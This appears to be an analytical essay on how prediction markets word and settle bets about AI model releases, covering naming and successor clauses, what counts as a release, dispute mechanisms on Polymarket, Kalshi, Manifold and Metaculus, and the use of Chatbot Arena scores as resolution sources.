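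For Fable's line, Polymarket stopped using version numbers and relied on Anthropic's description instead. According to the rules on Polymarket Explorer, a model would count as the next of its kind if its official name included "Mythos" or if Anthropic called it "Mythos-class" or similar. This rule works well even if Anthropic changes the model's name, as long as it keeps using the phrase.

Companies also release intermediate versions, and whether these count depends on how large a step the question's author had in mind. Manifold's *When will Deepseek V4 be released?* is about a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The model "does not have to be named V4 explicitly" and can be whatever succeeds V3. DeepSeek then released V3.1, which reasoned somewhat better and accepted longer inputs. Because V3.1 came after V3, a literal reader could have claimed that it settled the question. One trader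 wrote that he would be "extremely surprised" if V3.1 alone were enough.

Polymarket's rules for the same model closed that gap and several others. They excluded V3.5, and the version on Accrue's *Will DeepSeek V4 be released on May 3, 2026?* also excluded "V4-Lite", "V4-Mini", specialized models and DeepSeek's separate R series. Without these exclusions, someone could present any of those products as V4.

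Even the order of version numbers can be unclear. Polymarket's *Grok 4.20 released by...?*, about a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted a successor to Grok 4.1 but excluded "Grok 4.12 or similar". If 4.20 is a decimal, it equals 4.2 and is the next step after 4.1, but if it is a software version number, it is the twentieth revision of Grok 4 and Grok 4.2 is the second. If xAI had released a "Grok 4.2", traders couldn't have told from the name alone whether it counted and would have had to rely on the successor clause.

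### Models that do not arrive

DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model drew wide attention in January 2025, and people expected an R2 within months. Polymarket opened a contract on whether the next R model would be out by 30 April. An R2, an R3 or a model "clearly positioned as a successor to DeepSeek-R1" would count, but an R1.5 would not. As the deadline came, traders were paying 99.9 cents for No, according to Polymarket Explorer. Trading volume had reached about $216,000 by then.

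Grok 5 has a longer history of missed dates. In November 2025 Musk said it would come in the first quarter of 2026, but by June the release had slipped several times, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish news report. PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?* shows that the Polymarket contract for a release by the end of 2025 had fallen to 0.2%. On 3 June 2026 traders gave a 6% chance of a release by the end of that month, according to ClearMarket's *Grok 5 released by December 31?*. But Kalshi's price that day for a release before October was 83%, according to ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?*.

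In August the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6, which Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* calls the new flagship. Polymarket's Grok 5 rules excluded products labelled "Grok 4.5 or similar", which almost certainly covers 4.6. People who had bought Yes because they expected xAI to keep improving its models were right about that, but the new flagship could not make their Grok 5 contracts pay out.

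If a model isn't released by the deadline, a question about whether it will be released clearly resolves to No. Questions about what the model will be like are harder to settle, because a model that doesn't exist has no test scores. Manifold's *R2 / V4-Thinking METR 50% time horizon* dealt with this in advance. Traders bet on how long a task R2 could complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. If DeepSeek released a "V4-thinking" instead, that would count as R2, and so would V4 itself if it was built as a reasoning model. If DeepSeek released both a V4 and an R2, only R2 would count. Without such a rule, the market's creator might have had to void the question and return the stakes.

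### Released to whom, and for how long

A model can exist, carry the right name and still not be "released". The markets on Anthropic's models drew that line in different places.

| Question | What is enough | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5, Polymarket | Public access that Anthropic has announced, including an open beta or an open waitlist | A closed beta or other private access |
| Claude 5, Manifold | Free or paid access without individual vetting, including an open waitlist | Invitations, research programmes, tests on a random sample of users, anonymous appearances on benchmarks |
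| Claude 5, Kalshi, on Solflare | Public access, even if only on an expensive subscription | A closed beta |
| Claude Fable, Manifold | Public use, access for developers, or a listing in a major cloud catalogue | No exclusions in the definition |
| Claude Opus 5, Manifold | Access for paying subscribers or through the public developer interface | Use only inside the company or by its safety testers |

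Polymarket also revised its requirement that a model be publicly announced. Under the rules for *Grok 4.4 released by...?* on Polymarket Explorer, an accessible model counts without an announcement if the company's website labels it with the version name. Placeholder text and labelling errors don't count. The change matters because companies sometimes make a model available before announcing it, and sometimes a version name appears on a website before there is a model to go with it.

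The 9 June launch immediately tested these definitions because Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards that pass requests on some subjects, such as cybersecurity, to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and only selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The public version therefore did not have "Mythos" in its name.

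By the next day, Polymarket's traders had priced a contract on the release of "a Claude Mythos model" by 9 June at 100%. Kalshi's traders were still waiting in September for a comparable contract to pay. According to *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026), when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Kalshi had one set of contracts on the next Mythos-class model and another on the release of Mythos to the public. The first set paid Yes, because Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1. The second didn't pay, because access to Mythos 5.1 "remains limited to a small set of vetted organizations". Hari attributes the difference to a single clause about who may use the model, and says that traders who bought because of the headline lost money.

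Manifold had separated the question of the name from that of the release date in the spring. Its market *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?* was a bet only on the model's public name, and at one point traders gave "Mythos" a 59% chance. Someone confident about the date but not the name could have used a market like this to hedge a bet on the date.

Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after the launch, to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. These dates come from the standing instructions that Anthropic later gave to Opus 5, as quoted in Willison (2026).

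One of Polymarket's Claude 5 contracts expired on 12 June itself. Its rules required Anthropic to make the model available by then but not to keep it available, so three days of access were enough. Under the rules of Manifold's large Claude 5 market, "country-level bans do not prevent resolution". The author presumably meant a model that people in some countries couldn't use. Here, one government's order led the company to withdraw the model from everyone, which is a different case.

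The suspension complicated at least one existing question. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions until 22 June and then charge extra for it. In Manifold's *Will Claude Fable 5 be a accessible in a Claude max 20x*, traders bet on whether subscribers to an expensive plan would still have it within their normal allowance on 23 June. After the government's order, one trader wondered what would happen if the model came back only in the United States or only after identity checks. Another couldn't tell whether the order made Yes more or less likely. Nobody had access on 23 June, for a reason unrelated to the pricing decision the question was about.

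Polymarket quickly opened new contracts on when Fable 5 would return. On 14 June traders gave a 16% chance that it would be back by 15 June, 55% by 22 June and 77% by 1 July, according to Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 17?* records that a contract for 17 June resolved No. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the last day that counted for the 1 July contract. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* listed the 3 July contract at 99 cents that day and warned readers that a price does not settle a contract.

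The rules for these contracts were evidently written with the earlier confusion over names in mind. Under the rules on Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*, a model with another name would count if Anthropic or credible reports confirmed that it was the same model. A return for only some nationalities would also count. But the rules accepted any model named "Claude Mythos", including a hypothetical "Claude Mythos X", so a completely new model with that name could have counted as the return of the old one.

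### GPT-5 under another name

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wasn't sure the company would use the name GPT-5. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5* therefore covered the "anticipated model" even if it had another name. A model with another name would count only if OpenAI or Altman made it clear that this was the one everyone had been expecting to be called GPT-5.

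Polymarket's standard successor clause, which it used for Claude 5 and Grok 5, differs from Manifold's. Suppose OpenAI had released its new flagship as "Orbit" and announced that this was the model formerly known as GPT-5. Both clauses would have led to Yes. If OpenAI hadn't mentioned GPT-5, but every newspaper had called Orbit the successor to GPT-4, Orbit would have had a strong claim under a clause like Polymarket's but would have failed under Manifold's, which required confirmation from OpenAI.

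Manifold's clause is better at preventing disputes, since it specifies who must speak and what happens if they don't. But OpenAI could decide the outcome by its choice of words. The author also kept the right to update the criteria "to better match the spirit of the question", which protects traders from a silly result but leaves them unsure of the terms. None of this mattered, because OpenAI released the model as GPT-5 in August 2025.

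A question that names a model is harder to settle when it also includes a test score. An example is the condition "GPT-5 scores above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam" with a deadline at the end of 2025. The exam is a benchmark of very hard questions written by specialists. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, as Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. If GPT-5.2 passed 40% and the original GPT-5 never did, it would be unclear whether the condition had been met.

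If a question names GPT-5 and the only candidate is GPT-5.2, the answer is No on a strict reading of the name, but Yes if "GPT-5" is taken to mean a family of models. Under Polymarket's usual wording, Claude 4.5 doesn't count as Claude 5. This shows that decimals matter, but not whether a version above the named number counts. The purpose of the bet is a better guide. GPT-5.2 should count if the bettors disagreed about how good OpenAI's models would be by the end of the year, but not if they disagreed about one particular launch.

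A model from Google or Anthropic wouldn't count on any of these readings, even if it scored 60%. For people who are arguing about AI in general, that is a serious flaw. The original GPT-5 is one of the GPT-5 family, and the family is one part of everything that AI companies release. So

P(GPT-5 passes) ≤ P(some GPT-5 version passes) ≤ P(any company's model passes).

A low price on the first condition is therefore compatible with near-certainty about the third.

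Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* shows how to ask about the third directly. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, an earlier model, only to selected organisations. The question resolves to the date when the public can use any model that matches Mythos Preview's published scores on at least three of five coding benchmarks, such as 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The product's name matters only for setting these thresholds.

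### False statements in the question itself

Traders also rely on the background given with a question, which was wrong in several of these markets. Rumours of a Claude Sonnet 5 persisted at the start of February 2026, and prediction markets put the chance of its release at around 80%, according to Manifold's *Was sonnet 5 meant to be released instead of Opus 4.6?*. On 5 February Anthropic released Opus 4.6 instead.

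Manifold's *Will Claude 5 be released before June 1?* (2026) nevertheless presents the rumour as fact. Its description, which an AI wrote, tells traders that Sonnet 5 "launched Feb 3, 2026" and gives a price and a record score on a coding benchmark. The question's rules count variants "like Claude 5 Sonnet" as Claude 5, so if this background had been true, the answer would already have been Yes when the market opened. The description avoids that conclusion by adding that Sonnet 5 is only a mid-tier model and "not the full Claude 5 release", a distinction that the rules don't make.

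The flagship question on Manifold contains a more cautious version of the same mistake, that Sonnet 5 "launched/leaked" around 3 February. Three AI agents using Opus 4.6 run the account that created the question, CalibratedGhosts. In the comments, the agents dated the release of Opus 4.6 to April 2025, ten months too early, and a human trader corrected them more than once. By May, the account was correctly telling traders in its Opus 5 market that Sonnet 5 had not yet come out.

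Other errors look like leftovers from copying. The rules for Accrue's *Grok 5 released by...?* require the release to be publicly announced "by Anthropic", which doesn't make Grok. Kalshi's Claude 5 contract, as Solflare shows it, relies for verification on OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Probably no one would enforce either requirement, but a trader who notices one of these errors has reason to wonder how carefully the rest of the rules were written.

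### A better version of one question

Manifold's question about a Claude 5 release before June is a good candidate for repair. Only three people had traded on it and its price was 48%, so little was at stake, but it has most of the faults described above. It requires a model "officially named 'Claude 5'", accepts variants without saying how far they may vary, excludes invitation-only access and beta restrictions, and includes a false history. Here is one way to redraft it:

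> Will Anthropic release a fifth-generation Claude model before 1 June 2026, US Eastern time? A model counts if its official name includes "Claude" and a version number of 5 or higher, in any order and with any other words. A model without a version number counts if Anthropic states in writing, within 14 days of its release, that it succeeds the Claude 4 generation. Models with a version number below 5 do not count. Anthropic has released a model once any adult in the United States can use it for 24 hours in a row, free or for a fee, without individual approval, even if Anthropic later withdraws it. If no model meets these conditions before the deadline, the answer is No, whatever the reason. The companion question is whether any company will release, before the same deadline, a model that reaches the listed scores on at least three of five listed benchmarks.

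The new version also leaves out the background, since traders can look up which models exist. Fable 5 was released just over a week after the deadline, so the answer is No under either version. If it had been released in May, traders using the original would have had to argue over whether "Claude Fable 5" is a variant of "Claude 5". The new version would count it without that argument, and it excludes Mythos 5 because its users needed approval.

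Each addition has a drawback. The naming rule is easy to apply because it is broad, but it would also count a small, cheap "Claude Haiku 5" that was weaker than Opus 4.6. Someone who bet No because they expected slow progress could lose because of a minor product. The written statement about succession covers a complete change of name, but it lets Anthropic settle the bet with a sentence in a press release and can delay the answer by two weeks.

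The definition of release leaves out models that only selected organisations can use, although anyone who wants to know what AI is capable of may care about those models. The rule on withdrawal is also a choice. If it instead required that the public could still use the model at the deadline, Polymarket's June contract would have settled as No, even though people had started using the model three weeks earlier. At midnight on 30 June the government had lifted its controls, but Anthropic had not yet restored access.

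Resolving to No when no model with the name appears is simple, but it treats a delay, a cancellation and a release under a name the rule doesn't cover as the same outcome. The question's author could instead void the question if the model is cancelled or renamed. But people who correctly doubted that the model would ever come out would then only get their stakes back, so they would have little reason to bet on their doubts.

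The companion question comes closest to an argument about AI progress, but it also takes the most work. Its author has to choose benchmarks and thresholds that models are neither almost certain to meet nor almost certain to miss, and a second question divides an already very small group of traders. Like Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, it also depends on what people publish. Manifold's Mythos Preview question, for example, counts only scores reported through official leaderboards.

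## Who decides a disputed outcome, and what they can decide

Someone may have to decide how even a carefully drafted question applies to events that nobody foresaw. Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi give that job to different people, with different powers. A bet on the same event can therefore pay in full on one site and nothing on another.

### The author or the staff

On Manifold, a question's author normally decides its outcome. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says authors should clarify criteria that are too vague or that no longer work after an unexpected event, and should not exploit loopholes in their own markets.

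Manifold's instructions allow moderators to settle a question with an obvious answer at once if its author has done nothing on the site for two weeks. If the author is still active, they first post a reminder and wait a day. When the criteria are unclear, they try to get a ruling from the author, even if that takes a couple of months. If this fails, three moderators can settle the question, but only if they all favour the same reading. Otherwise they void it, which Manifold calls N/A.

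Manifold's moderators rarely overturn an author's ruling. They may correct one that "everyone agrees" is wrong, but if the ruling can be defended, "even if poorly", they can only suggest a change. According to an early version of the site's FAQ, Manifold didn't enforce resolutions, so nothing would happen if an author resolved a market incorrectly.

Letting a question's author decide the outcome is cheap, and the author, who knows what the question was meant to find out, can correct for bad wording. But traders then have to predict how the author will rule as well as what will happen.

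Only Metaculus administrators can resolve public questions on the site. Question authors can't reserve that power for themselves, and staff reject most questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, according to the Metaculus guidelines for question writers. Administrators can void a question in two ways. They resolve it as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. They annul it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or if events have overturned one of the question's assumptions.

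Under Metaculus's rules, the Manifold question about whether subscribers would still have Claude Fable 5 on 23 June could have been annulled, because it was written on the assumption that Anthropic's pricing would decide the outcome, and the government's order made that assumption false. A question about a test score that a laboratory claimed but nobody could confirm might instead be resolved as Ambiguous. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts in either case.

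Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract. If two careful people reasonably read the text differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Administrators therefore follow the text where they can, and are more willing to clarify a question that has just opened. They treat complaints about the wording more sceptically if nobody raised the problem while people could still forecast.

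Resolving a question still takes common sense. A question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 obviously doesn't count the bombings of 1945. But when someone asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026, not knowing that it already had, Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous.

According to the LessWrong discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, moderators rewrite most vague questions before they appear on Metaculus, but many still resolve ambiguously. The discussion also includes a complaint that the site's long criteria are hard to write and understand.

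For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria who has the final say, like the judge or panel in a private bet. Private bettors have the advantage that they can bargain over the judge before they stake anything, but Marcus and Brundage, and the parties to the growth bet, have put off choosing judges. They may have to agree on them when one side already expects to lose and so has a reason to insist on a sympathetic judge.

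### A bond, a challenge and a vote

Polymarket leaves most resolutions to UMA, a blockchain project that runs an "optimistic oracle". An oracle is a service that tells a program what happened in the outside world, and this one is optimistic because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket's documentation describes the steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
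2. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A dispute opens a second round, with a new proposal that people can again challenge.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, people submit evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours. Holders of UMA's token then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days to settle. While a market is open, the company can publish "additional context" that voters should consider, but this context can't change the question's fundamental intent.

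The proposer of a correct answer gets the bond back with a reward, usually $5 according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. A wrong or premature proposal forfeits the whole bond. If p is the chance that the proposal succeeds, someone who is interested only in the reward breaks even when

p × 5 = (1 − p) × 750,

which gives p = 750 ÷ 755, or about 99.3%. People who propose outcomes for the reward therefore have good reason to wait until the answer is almost certain.

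A trader with a large position faces different incentives. Suppose she holds 10,000 contracts that will be worthless if the market resolves correctly. If she proposes the wrong outcome and nobody objects within two hours, she collects $10,000. If someone catches her, she loses $750. She would break even on average if the chance that nobody objects were about 7% (750 ÷ 10,750).

Traders on the other side of the market deter a proposer from submitting a wrong outcome, because they are watching and can dispute it until the system accepts it. This safeguard is strong in a market with thousands of traders but weaker in a small market on an obscure AI benchmark. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* reports that a market on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers resolved wrongly, and notes that the system assumes someone is available to dispute an incorrect proposal.

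Software flaws can also prevent disputes. The security firm ChainSecurity audited the programs that settle Polymarket's sports bets. Its *Code Assessment of the UMA Sports Oracle Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that if the text of a request ran to more than 8,066 bytes, people could propose an answer but not dispute it. The developers fixed this. The audit also describes an override that allows administrators to settle a game with any result they choose, so Polymarket hasn't given up all control, at least in sports.

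Polymarket's system settles easy cases quickly, and no employee has to decide who gets paid, but in hard cases it leaves questions of interpretation to voters whom the traders didn't choose. For example, Polymarket's successor clause for Claude 5 left open who had to recognize the successor, so in a dispute the token holders who vote would have had to decide that too.

### The exchange applies its own rules

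Kalshi decides outcomes itself. Each contract's terms name a "source agency", such as TIME for the magazine's awards, and Kalshi's staff apply the terms to what that source publishes. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve, usually depending on when the source's data arrive. If the outcome is unclear or disputed, a committee of the company's board can make a binding decision.

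Traders can't appeal that decision to an independent body, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. It quotes a trader who lost money when Kalshi resolved an Oscars market incorrectly and who described the only recourse as "Yell at them in discord."

Kalshi can also decline to choose between Yes and No. Its traders had bet $47.3 million on who would perform at the February 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing the words, but without a microphone. Under Kalshi's rules, dancing on stage without singing or playing an instrument did not count as a performance. The company was not sure whether she had sung, so it froze trading and settled the contract at its last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket resolved its own version to Yes. According to the law firm Steptoe's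 account of the case, one trader who had bet on Yes complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700.

Kalshi's rule clearly defined performing, but no definition could establish what Cardi B did. Steptoe advises exchanges to specify in advance which evidence will decide such a case and to limit their own discretion. Kalshi does this in some contracts. Under its terms for one type of golf contract, the market settles at the "last fair price" if a player withdraws before teeing off, although Kalshi still decides what that price is.

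### What each trader gains from a void

When the criteria fit the events badly, the decider may be able to rule Yes or No, return the stakes, pay each side part of the pot, or wait for better evidence. A trader's preference among these options depends on what they hold and sometimes on what they paid for it. The table shows the profit or loss, in cents per contract, for three traders in the same market. Its last row uses the Cardi B settlement price.

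| Decision | Bought Yes at 80 cents | Bought Yes at 20 cents | Bought No at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +20 | +80 | −20 |
| No | −80 | −20 | +80 |
| Refund | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split | −30 | +30 | +30 |
| Settlement with Yes at 26 cents | −54 | +6 | +54 |

A trader who bought Yes at 80 cents gets the full 80 cents back from a refund but only 50 cents from an even split. A trader who bought early, at 20 cents, makes no profit from a refund but makes 30 cents from an even split.

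During a dispute, traders compare these amounts with what they expect from a ruling. If the probability that the decider will rule Yes is q, a Yes contract is worth q × 100 cents on average. Its holder should prefer a refund to a ruling if they paid more than that, and an even split to a ruling if q is below 50%, whatever they paid.

Suppose q, the chance that a ruling favors Yes, is 60%. If the dispute goes to a ruling, a Yes contract is worth 60 cents on average and a No contract 40. A trader who paid 80 cents for Yes does best with a refund, which returns the 80 cents, compared with 60 from a ruling or 50 from an even split. A trader who paid 20 cents for Yes does best with a ruling, which is worth 60 cents, compared with 50 from a split or 20 from a refund. A trader who paid 20 cents for No does best with a split, which pays 50 cents, compared with 40 from a ruling or 20 from a refund.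 Each of them can argue that the outcome they prefer is the fair one.

Refunds are also difficult if people have already resold their contracts. Suppose Ann buys Yes at 20 cents, with Bob putting up 80 cents for No, and later sells her contract to Carol for 80 cents. To refund both Bob and Carol, the site needs $1.60, but the pot holds only $1. The missing 60 cents is Ann's profit, which she may already have spent. According to a notice reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, Manifold announced that it would generally stop letting creators void their markets because traders were cashing out profits that a void later took back. An even split avoids this problem, since the two halves always add up to the dollar in the pot.

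Traders can also exploit authors who void markets too readily. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Manifold user dreev argues that authors should resist doing so. In a reply, JoshuaWilkes describes a trader who notices an ambiguity and, instead of asking about it, buys the side with the higher reward. The trader plans to demand a void if the author rules the other way. If the author always gives in, the trader can profit without risking a loss.

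Manifold has also allowed authors to resolve a market to a probability. If an author settles at 75%, traders who bought Yes for less make a profit and those who paid more take a loss. Kalshi's settlement at the last price has the same effect, except that the market sets the figure. Traders who expect a freeze have a reason to push the price in their favour beforehand, so this method is less neutral than it looks.

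### The Architects of AI

On 11 December 2025 TIME named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. People had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi, as the political scientist Erin Lockwood reports in *The limits of prediction markets* (2026). The options included "AI", Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, but not "Architects of AI".

Kalshi and Polymarket both refused to pay out on "AI", which had been a favourite. Robinhood, a broker that passes its customers' orders to exchanges such as Kalshi, showed "AI" at 54 cents and Huang at 23 on its page *TIME's Person of the Year for 2025?*. Bettors had put more than $6 million on "AI" at Polymarket alone, according to 404 Media.

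Under Kalshi's terms, TIME had to have "explicitly named" a winner in the award itself or shown them on a cover. A cover picture counted only for human beings associated with a group or concept that had won. The terms gave the example that if TIME chose "ChatGPT", contracts on "AI" would lose, because two things can be "conceptually linked" without being synonymous.

People who had bet on "AI" answered that the title contained the word. TIME had also printed two covers, one showing the executives and the other dominated by the letters "AI", according to Kotaku's *Prediction Market Gamblers Can’t Believe They Just Lost A $20 Million Bet*. On a quick reading, that meets the "explicitly named" test.

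They could have made a better argument from another part of the terms, which said Kalshi would use "the most simple meaning reasonable" if TIME's language didn't specifically refer to a person or organization. One of its examples was TIME's choice for 2017, "The Silence Breakers", which would count as a win for "the Me Too movement". Since Kalshi was prepared to count a title given to people as a win for their movement, a trader might reasonably have expected it to count the architects of AI as a win for AI.

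The comparison doesn't quite work, because the Me Too movement was made up of the people who broke their silence, whereas AI isn't made up of the people who build it. TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year* also quotes TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, as saying that nobody had had a greater impact than "the individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI". The large letters on the second cover couldn't justify paying "AI" either, since only pictures of people counted. In a separate Kalshi market on whether the winner would be human, a group made up entirely of people counted as human. Kalshi's refusal to pay "AI" was therefore sound under its own terms.

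Traders may not have seen those terms. Tangermann's *Please Enjoy Laughing at the Prediction Markets, in Full Meltdown* quotes a short summary for "AI" that includes neither the ChatGPT example nor the rule about pictures. Robinhood's page mentioned the picture rule but not the example. Traders had to open the full contract to find the example, which is the passage that comes closest to settling the matter.

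The exchanges disagreed about the executives. Lockwood points out that Kalshi paid people who had bet on Huang, while Polymarket did not. According to Briefly's *Kalshi users are in an uproar*, Polymarket explained in a note that its market was about who was named, "not what is depicted on the cover".

Lockwood takes the split as evidence that these markets depend on human interpretation, however automated they look. They generally do, but this split owes at least as much to the wording. Kalshi had a written rule that made the cover count for people, while Polymarket applied a test based only on the name, so two judges reading literally could have reached the same two results.

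Polymarket has since changed its test. Under its rules for the 2026 award, as copied on Struct's *TIME Person of the Year 2026*, a person can win by appearing on the cover if they are directly associated with the winning group. The rules state that Sam Altman would have won in 2025 on this basis. They also add Kalshi's point about ChatGPT and allow TIME's feature article to be used to interpret an unclear title. The new wording makes the outcome of the next dispute easier to predict.

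The creator of Manifold's *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* had a harder job, because the payouts for all the answers had to add up to 100%. The creator assigned about 12% each to Altman, Huang, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, 51% to "Other", and nothing to "Artificial Intelligence". The creator reasoned that Wikipedia listed eight winners and the market had named four of them, so each of those four should get about an eighth.

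The market's rule was that if several options turned out to be true, they would get "an even split of 100%". If "Other" counts as one option, five options were true, and a literal reading would give each 20%. The author's method is fairer to the eight people but follows the rule less closely. Someone who had bought Huang at 14% lost a little under the author's ruling but would have made a profit under the literal reading.

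Traders also argued about what "AI" meant in this market. The option's full label was "Artificial Intelligence (Including ChatGPT or any other variation)", and one trader insisted that the architects of AI were a variation of AI. Another replied that a pizza maker is not a variation of pizza. The market's author had asked for advice on Manifold's Discord server before ruling, and a participant told the objectors that a decision made with such care would almost never be reversed.

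Anyone who had bought "AI" at 54 cents lost the full 54 cents under the ruling. Voiding the question would have cost them nothing with a refund, or 4 cents with an even split. They therefore had a strong financial reason to argue that the question was unclear, even if they thought it was clear.

### Deciders with a stake in the answer

The creator of Manifold's TIME market also traded in it, didn't know when announcing the ruling whether it would bring a profit, and promised to put any profit into next year's market. One trader still suspected that the discussion on Discord had served to justify an outcome chosen in advance, but offered thin evidence, citing another user's confident bets and a similar style of writing.

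Manifold deliberately lets people create a market, trade in it and then judge it. Grugett, one of its founders, recalls that when the founders proposed this, "literally everyone we told this to, including YC partners, thought it was crazy". (YC is Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups.) He credits much of the site's success to letting anyone open a question without approval. If a market's author profits heavily from a doubtful ruling, moderators warn the author the first time, unless the fraud is obvious. If it is obvious, or the author does it again, they void or correct the market and report the author for a possible fine or ban.

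This leniency is easier to accept with play money than on Polymarket, where large sums can depend on a vote. Polymarket's account of its procedure doesn't exclude token holders from voting on markets they have bet on. A token holder who also has 100,000 Yes contracts gains $100,000 from a Yes vote, even if that result is wrong. Whether such voters can swing the result depends on how many tokens they control and how many other token holders vote.

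ChainSecurity's audit assumes that UMA is "fully trusted" to answer truthfully, so it is not evidence that the voters deserve that trust. It warns that voters may have too little incentive to vote if bonds or rewards are too small. An analyst writing in Delphi Digital's *UMA Optimistic Oracle + Multi-Sig Alternative* criticizes the system more broadly as "an easy attack vector", but this is an opinion and not a measurement of how often voters abuse their position.

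Kalshi deals with part of the problem by banning certain people from trading. Its 2025 rulebook bars anyone from trading a contract if they have any influence on its outcome, however small, or work for its source agency. TIME's staff therefore couldn't bet on TIME's choice, and Anthropic's executives couldn't bet on the release date of a model whose launch they control.

Kalshi has less to gain from a false ruling than a trader does, since its customers bet against one another and it doesn't keep the losers' stakes. But if a trader complains that a contract's wording was unclear, a committee of Kalshi's own board makes the final decision. Because Kalshi wrote the contract, the committee has an interest in finding the wording clear.

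Lockwood compares these arrangements with the market for credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In 2012 Greece retroactively changed the terms of its bonds, and the holders of swaps on them claimed payment. A standing committee agreed with them. Its members came from banks on both the buying and selling sides of the market, so they had interests of their own, but each side could watch the other. The closest equivalent among the AI bets is Marcus and Brundage's plan to choose judges they both accept. Litt and Besiroglu instead left the decision to one of the bettors.

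## Leaderboards and benchmarks as the source of the answer

Question writers can avoid many disputes about names by asking about a number that a third party publishes. If the question is which company's model stands first on a public leaderboard at noon on 31 October, the judge only has to read a web page and doesn't have to decide whether Claude Fable 5 is really Claude 5. Such a number also usually bears more directly on the argument about AI progress than a product name does. But the publisher can change how the number is produced, and the bettors have no say in the change.

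Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company has the "best AI model" depend on the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models. Trading in the August 2025 contracts reached $7.5 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. Kalshi uses the same leaderboard. By 14 August 2026, trading in its market on the year-end leader had passed $8.7 million, and traders gave Anthropic a 66% chance, according to *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a Brazilian news report by Lance!.

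### From votes to a score

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and doesn't count votes cast after that, according to Contrary Research.

The Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. If model A leads model B by d points, the model predicts that A will win a contest between them with probability

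P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The Arena calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of contests, but a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4%, so the "best" model may lose almost half its contests against the runner-up.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged. The Arena therefore has to set the level of the scale by convention. This is a weakness in the Polymarket contract on Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, since a change of convention could push an unchanged model over the threshold. The monthly contracts don't have this problem, but they can't measure the pace of progress, because some company would come first even if every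 laboratory stopped work.

### With and without style control

Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bold type and lists. The Arena tries to remove this effect with style control, which estimates from all the votes how much such features help a model win and adjusts the scores accordingly.

In an invented example, voters prefer model B to model A in 55% of contests, which puts B 35 points ahead (400 × log₁₀(55 ÷ 45) ≈ 35). B's answers are longer and have more lists. Suppose that difference in style would win 58% of contests between equally good answers, which is worth 56 points. Style control subtracts those 56 points from B's lead, which puts A 21 points ahead. A contract that settles on the ranking without style control would pay out on B's company, and one that settles on the ranking with it would pay out on A's, although both rankings use the same votes.

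Neither setting is obviously right. A long answer may win because it is padded or because it contains more information, and the adjustment can't fully separate the two causes.

Polymarket usually calls its contracts "best" when style control is off and "top" when it is on, but in September 2025 it had two contracts called "Will Anthropic have the top AI model on September 30?". Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the top AI model on September 30?* places one in the "best" group, and Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September? (Style Control On)* places the other in the "top" group. Google won in both groups, so the confusion cost nobody money. Google also won in October with style control off, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, and in December with it on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*.

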